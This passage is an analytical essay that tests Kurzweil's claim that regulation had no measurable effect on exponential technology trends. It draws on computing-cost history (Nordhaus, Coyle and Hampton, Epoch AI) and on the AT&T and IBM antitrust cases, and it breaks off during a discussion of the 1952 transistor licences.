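# Did exponential growth in computing and other technologies persist under heavy regulation?

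## What is the claim, and how can history test it?

Some technologies improve exponentially, by a roughly constant percentage every year, for decades. The best-known example is Moore's law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, who predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers have since found slower exponential improvement in many other products, but they disagree about what sustains it and what could stop it. Governments fix prices, license products, sue large companies and forbid exports, and any of these might hold a technology back.

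In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil argued that exponential growth in computing and other technologies had persisted despite regulation. Kurzweil is an American inventor who built early reading machines and speech-recognition software. In the book, he extends exponential trends forward to forecast that computers will overtake human intelligence within decades. If governments can slow those trends, his dates may be too early.

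### Kurzweil's argument

In chapter nine, Kurzweil answers critics including Leon Fuerth, a former national security adviser to US vice president Al Gore. Fuerth had told a 2002 conference that most Americans would not accept an elite uploading itself into cyberspace, and that the whole country would debate the matter. Kurzweil generalized this into the criticism that regulation will slow and then stop the acceleration of technology. He replied that regulation had so far had "no measurable effect on the trends discussed in this book", although those trends had run "with extensive regulation in place". He added that only "a worldwide totalitarian state" would keep the forces behind technical progress from growing.

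Kurzweil calls those forces the law of accelerating returns, which he had already set out at length in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). Engineers use each generation of tools to design the next one. As a technology gets cheaper and more useful, investors put more money into it. When one method reaches its physical limits, another takes over, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes. On this account, progress has no single channel that a government could block. In 2005, Kurzweil thought that limits on stem-cell research had only hurried scientists toward other methods, and that callers were starting to escape telephone rules by talking over the internet. He compared such controversies to stones in a stream. Alan's *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)* quotes him still using the image in January 2020, when he said that no technology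 had been "held up for one week" by the ethical debates around it.

Kurzweil has stated the claim with varying strength. In the summary at the head of chapter nine he writes "little measurable effect", but in the full passage he writes "no measurable effect". In 2001 the exception he allowed was economic, not political. Mises Wire, a free-market outlet, quotes him as saying that people would have to "repeal capitalism" to stop the progression, though the outlet's writer argues that this repeal is well under way. In an interview with Lev-Ram (2017), *Why Futurist Ray Kurzweil Isn't Worried About Technology Stealing Your Job*, he went further than in the book and said that government decisions in general have "no impact on the basic trends". But at about the same time, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*, the transcript of a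 public conversation, he limited the predictable exponential path to information technologies.

Kurzweil's own book also casts doubt on the premise. One chapter before the passage on regulation, he praises the computer industry as "largely unregulated" and the software industry as almost completely so. Computing is his clearest example of exponential growth, but if it was barely regulated, its growth is no evidence that exponential growth survives regulation. A defender would have to answer that other kinds of law affected computing, through antitrust suits, control of the telephone network and export licences. That answer is reasonable, but it requires examining each kind of law separately.

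### The complaint about medicines

The same chapter eight contains a long complaint about regulators. Kurzweil writes that approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines, delays new health technologies by five to ten years. He estimates that each year's delay in heart-disease treatments results in a million American deaths. He also blames activists' opposition to genetically modified crops for delaying Golden Rice, a strain that supplies vitamin A, by at least five years. Some early readers took this complaint to be the book's real lesson on regulation. The columnist Sonia Arrison, for example, presented the book in TechNewsWorld as an argument for reforming the FDA and never mentioned the claim that regulation has no measurable effect.

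The two positions are compatible if regulators delay a technology without slowing its improvement. Suppose every drug waits eight years for approval. Patients in 2005 then take the drugs that laboratories had ready in 1997, and patients in 2015 take those from 2007. Patients are always eight years behind, and many may die because of the delay, but the drugs they receive improve as fast as those in the laboratory. The two positions may also concern different quantities. The price of reading a stretch of DNA can keep falling while treatments based on that DNA wait for approval.

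Part of the complaint doesn't fit this reading, however. Kurzweil also writes that existing rules slow down medical innovation "at every step", which is a claim about the rate of progress, not about a queue. He can't exempt medicines from the trends either, because in chapter nine he calls drugs "essentially an information technology" whose price-performance doubles every year. (His evidence there is that the price of AIDS drugs had fallen from tens of thousands of dollars per patient per year to nearly one hundred in poor countries.) If regulation slows medical innovation and medicines belong among the trends, at least one trend should show the effect.

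### Two replies

The first objection appeared the month the book came out. Fight Aging!'s *Regulation, Government, "The Singularity is Near"* (2005), a post on a website that campaigns for research into ageing, rejects the picture of research as a gel that flows elsewhere when squeezed. Its libertarian author argues that freedom and incentive can shrink everywhere at once, and that people have to fight for them. The author also thought Kurzweil's confidence bred passivity, because readers who believe that progress is inevitable have no reason to defend it. A commenter named David Canning gave the usual reply from Kurzweil's side, which is that some country will always lack the limiting rules, research will go there, and its success will press the stricter countries to relent.

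AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of artificial intelligence, argues that restricted research often does not move elsewhere. Its late 2023 essay, *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, responds to writers who held that a lasting ban on advanced AI would take a global police state, which is nearly the exception Kurzweil made in 2005. The group's main counterexample is American nuclear power, where, in its view, an ordinary regulator made new plants uneconomical while the rest of the economy kept growing. It reasons that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, which depend on skilled people, capital, the rule of law and the prospect of profit. A government that crushes such a cluster does not create another one abroad, and countries that violate international norms seldom attract inventors. Copying a finished technology is much easier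 than inventing it, so AI Impacts expects regulation to prevent inventions better than it prevents their spread.

Two of the essay's other cases bear only indirectly on Kurzweil's claim. Opposition from scientists and activists has kept researchers from even studying geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, though no explicit law forbids it. Regulators have made human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, almost non-existent. Societies have held back from both for decades, but neither had an established record of exponential improvement to interrupt. The group also acknowledges other limits: most technologies never face a ban, successful bans take concerted effort, the Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons and went on developing them, and most of the pauses on record have lasted about fifty years.

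Kurzweil and AI Impacts could both be right because they are writing about different things. Kurzweil mostly means broad aggregates, such as all of computing or all of biotechnology, while AI Impacts means single fields. If a government blocks one field and talent moves to another, Kurzweil can count the result as continued progress and AI Impacts can count it as a field that stopped. For a fair test, we have to choose the technology and the measure of progress before looking at the outcome.

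### Terms

An exponential trend is growth or decline by a constant percentage a year. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, who studied the costs of 53 technologies, write it for a cost *p* at time *t* as

*p*(*t*) = *p*(0) × e^(*μt*)

where *μ* is the yearly rate of change, negative if the technology is getting cheaper. On a logarithmic chart, where each step up the vertical axis multiplies the value by ten, such a trend is a straight line, and *μ* sets its slope. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double. For a falling cost the equivalent is the halving time, which equals 0.693 divided by the size of *μ*. Solar modules have become about 10% cheaper per year since 1980, by Farmer and Lafond's figures, so their halving time is between six and seven years.

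Price-performance is how much of a technology's output a fixed sum of money buys. For computers, it is measured in calculations per second per inflation-adjusted dollar. Kurzweil prefers it to counting transistors because it reflects every kind of improvement in the machine.

The learning rate is the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative production doubles, so it measures progress against production rather than time. With a learning rate of 20%, a product that costs $100 after the first thousand units costs $80 after two thousand and $64 after four thousand. If cost rises with experience, the learning rate is negative. Economists call the pattern of cost falling with cumulative production Wright's law. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, point out that it is mathematically equivalent to Moore's law as long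 as cumulative production grows exponentially. A government that limits how many units a company may build can therefore flatten the trend over time without changing the learning rate. Singh and colleagues also report that the economist William Nordhaus showed learning from production is very hard to separate from improvement that would have come anyway, so statistics alone may not reveal which law applies.

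"Regulation" covers at least four different things. Economic regulation is government control of prices, profits and entry to a market, as in the old telephone system, and it mainly affects a company's incentive to innovate. Safety regulation sets rules that a product or plant must satisfy before or during use, often through licensing, which adds time and cost to each new design. Antitrust law lets a government sue firms that abuse or seek a monopoly, which may open a market to newcomers or distract the company that has the best laboratory. Export control forbids or licenses sales to particular countries in order to hold back the buyer, but it also reduces the seller's revenue. Kurzweil's own examples fit these categories poorly, since a limit on public funding for stem cells is not regulation in any of the four senses.

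### Delay, slowdown and halt

A law can hinder a technology in three ways, and their numerical effects differ sharply. One example is a technology whose cost halves every two years.

Suppose a rule only delays progress, stopping all improvement for three years before it resumes at the old rate. If the technology's cost normally halves every two years, a three-year delay means missing one and a half halvings. At every later date, the technology therefore costs 2 to the power 1.5, or about 2.8, times what it would have cost without the rule.

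Suppose instead that the rule causes a slowdown, lengthening the halving time from two years to three. Over 30 years, the cost would halve ten times instead of 15, falling 1,024-fold rather than 32,768-fold. By then it would be 32 times as high as without the rule, and that gap would keep doubling every six years.

In a halt, cost permanently stops falling. The table shows the cost under each kind of hindrance as a multiple of what it would have been with no hindrance.

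| Years since the rule began | Three-year delay | Slowdown (halving time 2 → 3 years) | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 9 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 23 |
| 30 | 2.8 | 32 | 32,768 |

After three years, nobody could tell the delay from the halt. After nine, the delay and the slowdown have produced the same gap, and only the slope of the line distinguishes them. Verdicts on recent laws are therefore almost inevitably weak.

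The scale of the chart matters as much as the length of the record. A century of halving every two years is 50 halvings, a fall of about 15 powers of ten. On a chart of that range, the three-year delay shifts the line by 3% of the chart's height, or six millimetres on a page twenty centimetres tall. If the data points scatter at all, they hide the step. Kurzweil's favourite evidence, his curve of computing power since 1890, has this weakness. He told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that nobody could see the world wars or the Great Depression on it. That rules out a long halt, but a war or a law could still have delayed progress by several years, which is the kind of delay he accuses the FDA of causing.

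Random variation makes the effect of regulation harder to isolate. Farmer and Lafond found that a random walk with drift forecast technology costs better than a fixed trend line with temporary bumps. In a random walk with drift, each year's cost starts from last year's actual cost, then changes by the average rate plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so a bad year moves the whole future path, and the technology has no tendency to return to its old line. The cost records were short, often only 15 or 20 points, so they could not settle which model was right for single technologies, but pooling all 53 supported the random walk. Under this model, a regulatory delay should shift the path permanently, as in the table, but so should a strike, a shortage or bad luck. A shift in the line is therefore not enough to show that regulation caused it.

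### Choosing trends because they grew

Kurzweil's claim concerns "the trends discussed in this book", which he chose because they were exponential. If regulators had halted a technology in its infancy, it would have produced no trend for him to include. His examples therefore cannot show how many technologies regulation stopped.

Kurzweil's choice of machines for his charts makes harm from regulation harder to detect. The 2001 version plots 49 "famous" calculators and computers. The chart in his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, shows only the best price-performance achieved up to each date. That is a sensible way to measure the frontier, but if one country's rules held back its own manufacturers, the line would pass through the machines of another country or another firm, and the chart would not show the harm.

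A wider survey suggests that rapid exponential growth of the sort Kurzweil describes is the exception. Singh and colleagues sorted 97% of American patents into 1,757 technologies and estimated how fast each one improves. The estimates run from 1.9% a year, for mechanical devices that remove hair and wrinkles, to 228.8%, for the management of computer networks. More than 82% of the technologies improve by less than 25% a year, so they take about three years or longer to double in performance, and more than 60% improve by less than 12.5%. The team inferred these rates from how patents cite one another, using a method calibrated on about 30 technologies with measured performance. Any single figure therefore deserves caution, but the overall pattern is hard to dismiss. Price trends differ widely even within electricity generation. Farmer and Lafond found that the price of coal showed no long-run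 trend over 150 years, that the price of nuclear electricity in the United States rose two- or threefold, and that solar modules became some 2,330 times cheaper between 1956 and 2013.

Kurzweil told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that he had projected the computing curve forward in 1981 and that computing was still on the curve 36 years later. A forecast that comes true is better evidence than a pattern picked out afterwards, so this supports the claim that computing grows exponentially. It gives less support to the claim about regulation, which has to be tested on heavily regulated technologies chosen without regard to how they turned out.

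### Growth without a comparison

If a technology grows under regulation, we can conclude that regulation did not halt it, but it would be the other mistake to infer that regulation did no harm. To judge the harm, we need to estimate what would have happened without the regulation. Suppose a technology's cost halves every three years under heavy regulation but would have halved every two years without it. The cost would still follow a straight line on a logarithmic chart, yet by the thirtieth year it would be 32 times what it would have been without regulation. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil held that computing's doubling time had itself shrunk, from three years to two and then to one. If technologies accelerate like this when nobody interferes, even steady exponential growth could be a sign of a slowdown.

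Critics of regulation can make the same mistake when they blame a new rule for the cost increases that follow it. The rule may be the cause, but costs might have risen anyway because the product grew more complex or the easy improvements ran out.

Historians cannot rerun the century under different rules, so they compare the same technology in countries with different rules, the same industry before and after a law, or two products that share their engineering but face different regulators. None of these comparisons fully isolates the effect of regulation. If research moves abroad, as Canning expected, the stricter country's rules speed up progress in the freer country, and the comparison exaggerates the harm. If a large country's rules discourage research everywhere, as AI Impacts believes happened with nuclear power, progress slows in the comparison country too, and the comparison understates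 the harm.

### What evidence would settle it

If a rule delayed a technology, we should see a pause or late start that matches the rule's dates, then improvement at the old rate, with a steady gap behind places or products that escaped the rule. Records of finished inventions waiting for permission are especially good evidence because they date the delay directly and do not depend on reading a chart.

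Evidence of a slowdown would be a lasting change of slope and a gap that keeps widening. The record has to cover several halving times on each side of the change, which means decades for a technology like solar modules. Slopes also change without government action. Farmer and Lafond saw several clear breaks among their 53 technologies, although these were not large or common enough to ruin their forecasts. To attribute a slowdown to regulation, the timing of the change therefore has to fit the regulation, and the comparison group has to keep its old slope.

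A halt is the easiest of the three to see, but also the easiest to misdescribe. Production may stop while engineers keep improving the design on paper, or sales may stop in one country while the best price-performance in the world keeps rising. One has to establish what stopped, where, and whether anything besides the law kept it from restarting. If a technology doesn't restart after the government lifts the rule, there was also some other obstacle, or the people who knew how to build it were gone by then.

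## How steady has the growth of computing power been?

Computing is Kurzweil's best example, and economists have measured it more carefully than almost any other technology. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) estimated the cost of a standard computation by successive methods, from clerks using pencil and paper to the personal computers of 2006.

### What a calculation has cost since 1850

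Nordhaus gave hand calculation a score of one, roughly the speed of someone who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. Mechanical calculators could do little except add, so he scored them on addition and treated multiplication as repeated addition. For electronic machines up to about 1975, he used a formula that combined calculating speed with memory, word length and the time needed to get data in and out. For later machines he used benchmark suites, which measure how fast a computer runs a set of demanding programs, such as a chess program and a compiler. He then linked all the scores into one index.

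Linking different tests across a trillion-fold range could let errors build up, so Nordhaus checked his index against a direct test. A colleague had a Dell personal computer perform a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. It was 470 billion times as fast as a person, compared with 410 billion in the index. Nordhaus calculated costs by converting each machine's price into an hourly charge, assuming 10% interest, 10% depreciation and 2,000 hours of use a year, and adding operating costs.

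From manual calculation to 2006, computing performance improved 1.7 trillion-fold to 76 trillion-fold, depending on the measure. Raw speed rose about two trillion-fold. The inflation-adjusted cost of a calculation fell about seven trillion-fold, and its cost in hours of labour fell about 73 trillion-fold.

Almost none of the growth in computing power happened before the 1940s. The calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as capable as a skilled clerk. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, a Japanese abacus champion won four of five events against the US Army's most expert operator of an electric calculator in Japan. But growth had already sped up by then. A statistical search found that the change most likely came in 1944, although the data cannot distinguish that year from the years around it. The cost of computing fell by 0.6% a year before the change, too little to distinguish from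 no change at all, and by 45% a year in the decade after it.

These percentages are values of *μ*, so the halving time for 1945–55 is 0.693 divided by 0.451, or about a year and a half. Because the decline compounds continuously, cost fell by 36% over a single year in that decade. By 1975–85 the rate had slowed to 22% a year, a halving time of 3.2 years. In 1985–95 it rose to 74%, a halving time of eleven months. Cost fell in every decade after the war, but more than three times as fast in the fastest decade as in the slowest.

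### A smooth curve or a line with bends?

Kurzweil's chart in *The Singularity Is Near* plots calculations per second per $1,000 across the twentieth century, and the points seem to follow one curve that bends gently upwards. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil attributes this continuity to five successive paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

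Kurzweil and Nordhaus drew on overlapping data. The source list for Kurzweil's chart, *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, includes figures by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Nordhaus also started from Moravec's figures, but he reported in *The Progress of Computing* (2002) that he went back to original sources because some of the figures were inaccurate.

The accounts of smooth acceleration and of an abrupt break differ most about the period before 1940, for which the evidence is weakest. Nordhaus concluded that there was hardly any progress in that period, but he had price and performance data he considered reasonably reliable for only 12 early technologies. In another dataset, which AI Impacts examined in *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), computing per dollar grew about 250-fold over the 48 years before the 1940s, doubling every six years. Growth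 could plausibly have accelerated smoothly if that dataset is right, but it must have sped up abruptly if Nordhaus is right.

The smooth curve also fits poorly after the war. Nordhaus's rate of progress fell three times in a row, from 45% a year to 43%, 36% and 22%, whereas steady acceleration would have raised it each decade. If the first rate had lasted until 1985, a calculation that year would have cost about one thirty-third of what it did. This large slowdown hardly shows on a chart of the whole century.

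In 2002, the Finnish technology researcher Ilkka Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, attacked the exponential story at the level of chips. He counted the transistors on Intel's microprocessors and found that the number doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 processor, and every 54 months in the Pentium to Pentium II generations. It then leapt, because Intel moved memory onto the processor chip. Tuomi also pointed out that, in the studies available around 1990, computer prices adjusted for quality had fallen by only 20% to 30% a year. At those rates prices halve in 37 to 23 months, not in the 18 months of popular versions of Moore's law. (Tuomi gives 45 and 32 months, which is how long a quantity takes to double when it grows by 20% or 30% a year.)

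Kurzweil replied in 2003, defending exponential growth. The economist Arnold Kling, in *The Pessimist*, thought the dispute was largely about the doubling time, which might be nearer three years than 18 months. If so, Kurzweil's main claim survives, since a quantity that doubles every three years still grows exponentially. Tuomi's own figures also support Kurzweil over the full period. Transistor counts rose from 2,250 in 1971 to 42 million in 2000, which is 14 doublings in 29 years, almost exactly the two-year pace that Moore forecast in 1975. But Tuomi was right that growth slowed in between, when the doubling time lengthened from 22 months to 54, even if a later jump made up the lost ground.

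Tuomi's and Nordhaus's price estimates differ partly because of method. Statistical agencies adjust a computer's price for the components inside it, and their method shows American computer prices falling by 18% to 31% a year between 1969 and 2004, depending on the index and the period. Nordhaus measured the price of completing a computing task and found declines of 51% to 58% a year. He also noted that buyers increasingly pay for things other than calculation. In late 2005, a Dell desktop cost $809 and the processor inside it cost $218.

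Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested the shape of the curve formally. They took six series, covering the storage, transmission and processing of information and the cost of each, and kept only the record-setting machines. They then fitted a family of curves for performance *y* at time *t*:

*y*(*t*) = (1 + *λ*(*α* + *βt*))^(1/*λ*)

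Here *α* and *β* set the level and the pace, and *λ* sets the shape. As *λ* approaches zero, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential. If *λ* is negative, the doubling time keeps shrinking. The team rejected the simple exponential because *λ* was significantly below zero in all six series, meaning that long-run growth had been faster than exponential. A curve with negative *λ* reaches infinity at a finite date, which is physically impossible, so such a trend must eventually break down.

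The result supports Kurzweil's claim of acceleration better than it supports the curve he proposed, a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. On a score that rewards fit and penalizes extra parameters, the double exponential did worse than the *λ* curve in four of six series. Two straight lines joined at a bend, which is roughly the pattern Nordhaus found, did better than the *λ* curve in five. But the differences were too small to establish which model was best, and Nagy and colleagues declined to interpret the bends as technological revolutions. This complicates the question of regulation, because a century of data does not settle whether the underlying rate was constant between bends or always rising.

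### Since 2005

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended the series for central processing units (CPUs), the main general-purpose chips in most computers. They averaged four standard benchmarks and matched them to chip prices. The cost of computation halved about every 1.5 years in 2000–05 and every 3.4 years in 2005–15. In 2015–22 the halving time was about 21 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 12 to more than 90 years.

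The last figure depends heavily on the test. Cost still halved every six or seven years for chips working on many tasks at once, a test that suits modern designs with several processing cores, but it rose for single tasks with heavy decimal arithmetic. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and similar work may have pushed up the price of chips good at such arithmetic. Shortages after 2020 may have worsened the slowdown, but it began before them.

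Meanwhile, some of the work had moved to graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations in parallel and now run most AI systems. Their cost of computation halved about every 2.1 years between 2006 and 2015 and every 3.7 years between 2015 and 2022. The combined halving time for CPUs and GPUs depends on the share of computing attributed to GPUs. If GPUs reached 5% of the total by 2022, the combined halving time since 2015 is 16 years; if they reached 50%, it is 3.6 years. Coyle and Hampton conclude that the fall in computing costs has slowed since the mid-2010s but did not slow earlier. The claim that there was no earlier slowdown is hard to reconcile with their own averages, in which CPU costs fell less than half as fast after 2005 as before.

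The newest data on specialized AI chips look much more like the old trend. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that the chips' performance per dollar rises by about 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate it doubles about every 1.7 years, close to the pace of the decade after 1945. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the company's P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but performs roughly 200 times as well, so its performance per dollar is about 37 times as high.

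These figures cover hardware at list price. Epoch AI relies partly on news coverage and price archives to fill in launch prices. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), which uses Epoch's data, leaves out electricity, cooling, buildings and gains from better software. Even so, the slowdown in CPUs clearly did not extend to every kind of computing.

### Do the bends match the laws?

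The table lists the main American legal dates beside the rates of decline. The rows up to 2006 come from Nordhaus and cover whole computers. The last three come from Coyle and Hampton, are converted to the same units, and cover only CPUs, so the two sets don't form one continuous series.

| Period | Fall in cost, % a year | Halving time | Legal events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1850–1945 | 0.6 | no clear trend | |
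| 1945–55 | 45 | 1.5 years | |
| 1955–65 | 43 | 1.6 years | 1956: consent decrees bind IBM and AT&T |
| 1965–75 | 36 | 1.9 years | 1969: government sues IBM |
| 1975–85 | 22 | 3.2 years | 1982: IBM suit ends; 1984: AT&T breaks up |
| 1985–95 | 74 | 0.9 years | 1986: floor prices for Japanese memory chips |
| 1995–2006 | 61 | 1.1 years | 1998: government sues Microsoft |
| 2000–05 (CPUs) | 45 | 1.5 years | |
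| 2005–15 (CPUs) | 21 | 3.4 years | |
| 2015–22 (CPUs) | 3 | 21 years | October 2022: controls on AI chip exports to China |

The boundaries between periods are less exact than the legal dates. Nordhaus divided the years after 1945 into decades in advance, and Coyle and Hampton chose 2015 partly to space their periods evenly. At best, the boundaries could match the legal dates to within a few years.

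The trend in computing power changed most in the 1940s, when government demand, rather than regulation, accelerated it. Armies wanted ballistic tables and help with designing atomic weapons, and engineers replaced gears with relays and then vacuum tubes. The median machine ran at less than one cycle a second in 1900–39 and at 25,000 in the 1940s. The Second World War is the most conspicuous feature of Nordhaus's data, although Kurzweil often says that the world wars do not show on his own curve.

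Engineering also explains the slowdown around 2005. Until then, a chip's power consumption had depended on its area, not on how many transistors it held, a pattern called Dennard scaling. Designers could shrink the transistors, pack in more of them and run them faster without overheating the chip. When Dennard scaling ended around 2004, clock speeds stalled and designers added more cores instead, which helps only when a program can divide its work among them. Growth slowed further after 2015, years before the export controls of 2022, as transistors approached physical limits.

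The consent decrees of 1956 had no visible effect on the growth of computing power. The growth rate fell from 45% to 43%, but the statistical error on that change is about eleven percentage points.

The 1970s are the only period when regulation looks like it may have slowed the growth of computing power. Growth slowed during the government's suit against IBM, and its rate more than tripled soon after the suit ended, as we would expect if the suit had done harm. However, by Nordhaus's estimates, growth had begun to slow before the suit started in 1969, and the further drop after 1975 narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. He could not determine the timing or the cause of the slowdown. AI Impacts cites a second study that found a slowdown in the 1970s and 1980s, but it adds little evidence because it relies on a list of computer prices that Nordhaus also used. The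 shift from older kinds of hardware to microprocessors could also explain the recovery.

Memory chip prices show another coincidence, which is not visible in the table. In the price index that Tuomi reproduces, they fell by 37% a year in 1980–85 but by only about 19% a year in 1986–91. In 1986, a trade agreement with Japan led the US government to set minimum prices for Japanese memory chips. Price floors should slow such a decline, but it stayed at about 19% a year in 1991–96, after the government had dropped them, so they cannot be the whole explanation. Despite any effect the agreement had on memory chips, computing as a whole had its fastest decade on record.

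### How long a delay could stay hidden

The scatter in the data gives a rough idea of how long a complete stoppage would have to last before anyone could see it.

One limit is the quality of the measurements. Nordhaus found estimates of the same early machines that differed by as much as a factor of three. At 45% a year, computing takes 2.4 years to improve that much. Later measurements are only somewhat better. For 1992–2002, one popular benchmark showed an improvement of 52% a year, while Nordhaus's index showed 62%. Over ten years that difference grows to a factor of 2.7, or nearly two years of progress. A delay of two years or less would therefore be too small to distinguish from the disagreement between measures.

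Statistical error sets a higher limit. In Nordhaus's regression, the error on the change in growth rate from one post-war decade to the next is mostly between eight and eleven percentage points, and a change normally has to be about twice its error to count as significant. Each year of complete standstill would lower a decade's average rate by four or five points, so a standstill would have to last about three and a half to five years before the regression could detect it.

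Such a pause happened at Intel, where processor speed, in instructions per second, stopped rising in 1982 for about three and a half years. Tuomi connects this with a growing mismatch between what chipmakers could build and what customers could use. A severe recession also hit the industry in 1984 and 1985. Nordhaus's series doesn't show the pause separately, only slow growth over the decade 1975–85. If a regulator had frozen Intel's designs for the same period, the effect might have been no easier to see in the series.

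A delay would have to be far longer to be detectable in the data from before the war. Nordhaus puts progress then at no more than about 3% a year, and at that pace a threefold improvement takes 37 years. Regulation could therefore have held back calculators for a generation without the effect being detectable in these data. For today's AI chips, the confidence interval around Epoch AI's growth rate adds up over nine years to about two years of progress in either direction.

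Kurzweil's phrase "no measurable effect" is therefore consistent with quite long delays. The record of computing since 1945 probably rules out a general delay of five to ten years, the length he attributes to the FDA, but it cannot rule out a delay of two or three years.

This growth also took place in an industry that rarely faced the kinds of regulation most likely to cause delay. The Nixon administration controlled prices across most of the American economy between 1971 and 1974, but a price ceiling seldom matters for a product whose price is falling by a third every year. The price floors of 1986 covered a few types of imported chip. From the early 1980s, makers of home computers needed approval from the US Federal Communications Commission, but the commission regulated the machines' radio interference, not their computing power. Antitrust suits affected particular companies, and export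 licences affected particular foreign buyers. Throughout these decades, companies did not need a regulator's permission to sell a faster processor to ordinary American customers.

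## Did antitrust cases slow the computer industry or speed it up?

In the early decades of American computing, the government intervened mainly through antitrust law. It sued AT&T, which ran most of the telephone network, and IBM, which made most of the country's large computers. Both companies settled in 1956 by signing consent decrees, which are court-approved agreements to accept binding conditions. The government sued IBM again in 1969 but dropped the case in 1982. It also sued AT&T again in 1974, and that case led to the company's breakup in 1984. Economists who measured invention after the two AT&T settlements found that it increased. The evidence on IBM is much less clear and consists mostly of recollection and argument.

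### AT&T's 1956 settlement

In the 1950s, AT&T and its subsidiaries, together called the Bell System, controlled 98% of the country's long-distance telephone facilities. Western Electric, the manufacturing subsidiary, made more than 90% of American telephone equipment. Bell Labs, the research subsidiary, had invented the transistor in 1947. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) describes the government's attempt to separate these businesses. The government sued in January 1949, alleging that the Bell System shut out rival equipment makers by buying from Western Electric and refusing to license patents. It wanted Western Electric split off from AT&T and divided into three competing companies. It also wanted AT&T to buy equipment through competitive bidding and license its patents at reasonable royalties.

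The Department of Defense, which relied on Bell Labs for weapons research, opposed breaking up AT&T. With the department's support, AT&T had the case frozen in 1952, during the Korean War. The next administration's attorney general invited the company to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury", and in 1954 AT&T offered to license its patents. Under the decree of January 1956, it had to license all its existing patents free of charge to any company except General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, which already exchanged patents with it. It could charge reasonable royalties on later patents. It also had to stay out of every business except telecommunications, so it could not sell computers on the open market. But it kept Western Electric, and a congressional subcommittee later called the decree "devoid of merit".

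The free licences covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all unexpired American patents. Only 42% of the licensed patents related mainly to telecommunications, because Bell Labs had also done extensive war work and basic research. Economists can therefore compare the decree's effects in telecommunications, which the Bell System controlled, with its effects in the many industries where Bell sold nothing.

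### What other inventors did with the patents

There is no complete record of inventions, so Watzinger and colleagues counted patent citations. A new patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on, even if its owner can use them for free. The researchers used only Bell patents published before the lawsuit, which the suit could not have influenced. They matched each of these 4,533 patents with non-Bell patents that had the same publication year, technology class and number of citations up to 1949, for a total of 70,180 controls. If both groups would otherwise have kept receiving citations at the same rate, any later gap between them measures the effect of the decree.

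The two groups of patents were cited at similar rates from 1949 to 1954. Citations to the Bell patents pulled ahead in 1955, when companies could already expect free licences, and the gap closed around 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample expired. In those six years, other companies cited each Bell patent about 0.135 times a year. Judging by the control patents, the figure would have been 0.115 without the decree, so the increase was 17%, with a margin of error from roughly 7% to 28%. If all 7,820 patents benefited equally, the decree produced about 940 extra citations. The team valued the resulting patents at up to $5.7 billion, but that assumes nobody would have made any of these inventions without the decree.

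The journal version, by Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), again reports a lasting increase, though its abstract gives no percentage. The American Economic Association's summary of that article, *Antitrust and innovation* (2021), puts the value of the extra patents at up to $5.8 billion, so the estimate probably changed little. But another version of the study, *Antitrust, Patents, and Cumulative Innovation*, reports that citations rose by only 7%, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

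Young, small companies and individual inventors accounted for about 70% of the increase. Their citations of Bell patents rose by 32%, while those of other companies rose by 6%, too little to distinguish from zero. Before the decree, Bell had charged royalties of 1% to 6% of a product's net price, and charged less to companies that could offer patents in exchange, which small inventors seldom could. A general boom in electronics probably doesn't explain the increase, because four companies that already shared patents with Bell, including General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, did not cite the Bell patents more often after the decree.

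Almost none of the extra citations came from telecommunications, the industry the government had meant to open. Anyone could now use Bell's telephone patents for free, but there was hardly anyone to sell telephones to, because the local Bell companies bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by other manufacturers. In other industries the Bell System didn't control the customers, so an inventor with a free licence could sell to them directly.

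The number of new patents shows a similar pattern to citations. In the narrow fields that contained a free Bell patent, other companies' patent applications rose by about 25% relative to similar fields without one. Telecommunications gained a little on this measure, and computing gained about as much as other fields.

The decree might also have held computing back by keeping AT&T, which owned Bell Labs, out of the business. Bell moved its research toward telecommunications and built on its own older patents less often, but this loss was less than a third of the gain among other companies. The laboratory did not shrink. Under rate-of-return regulation, AT&T's prices were controlled but allowed it to recover its costs plus an approved profit on its investment, so it had little reason to cut research. Nobody can know what computers AT&T would have sold in the 1960s, but Crandall and Jackson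 (2011) point out in *Antitrust in High-Tech Industries* that it never became a major computer maker after the government let it into the market in the 1980s, even though it bought the manufacturer NCR in 1991.

### The transistor licences

The most important Bell patents for computing were those on the transistor, and AT&T had opened them to other companies four years before the decree. In April 1952, it held a nine-day course on the technology for almost 40 companies. More than 30 then bought licences, each paying a $25,000 advance on royalties. Jack Kilby, who later co-invented the integrated circuit, attended Bell's training, and the young company that became Sony licensed the patents in 1953 to build a pocket radio.

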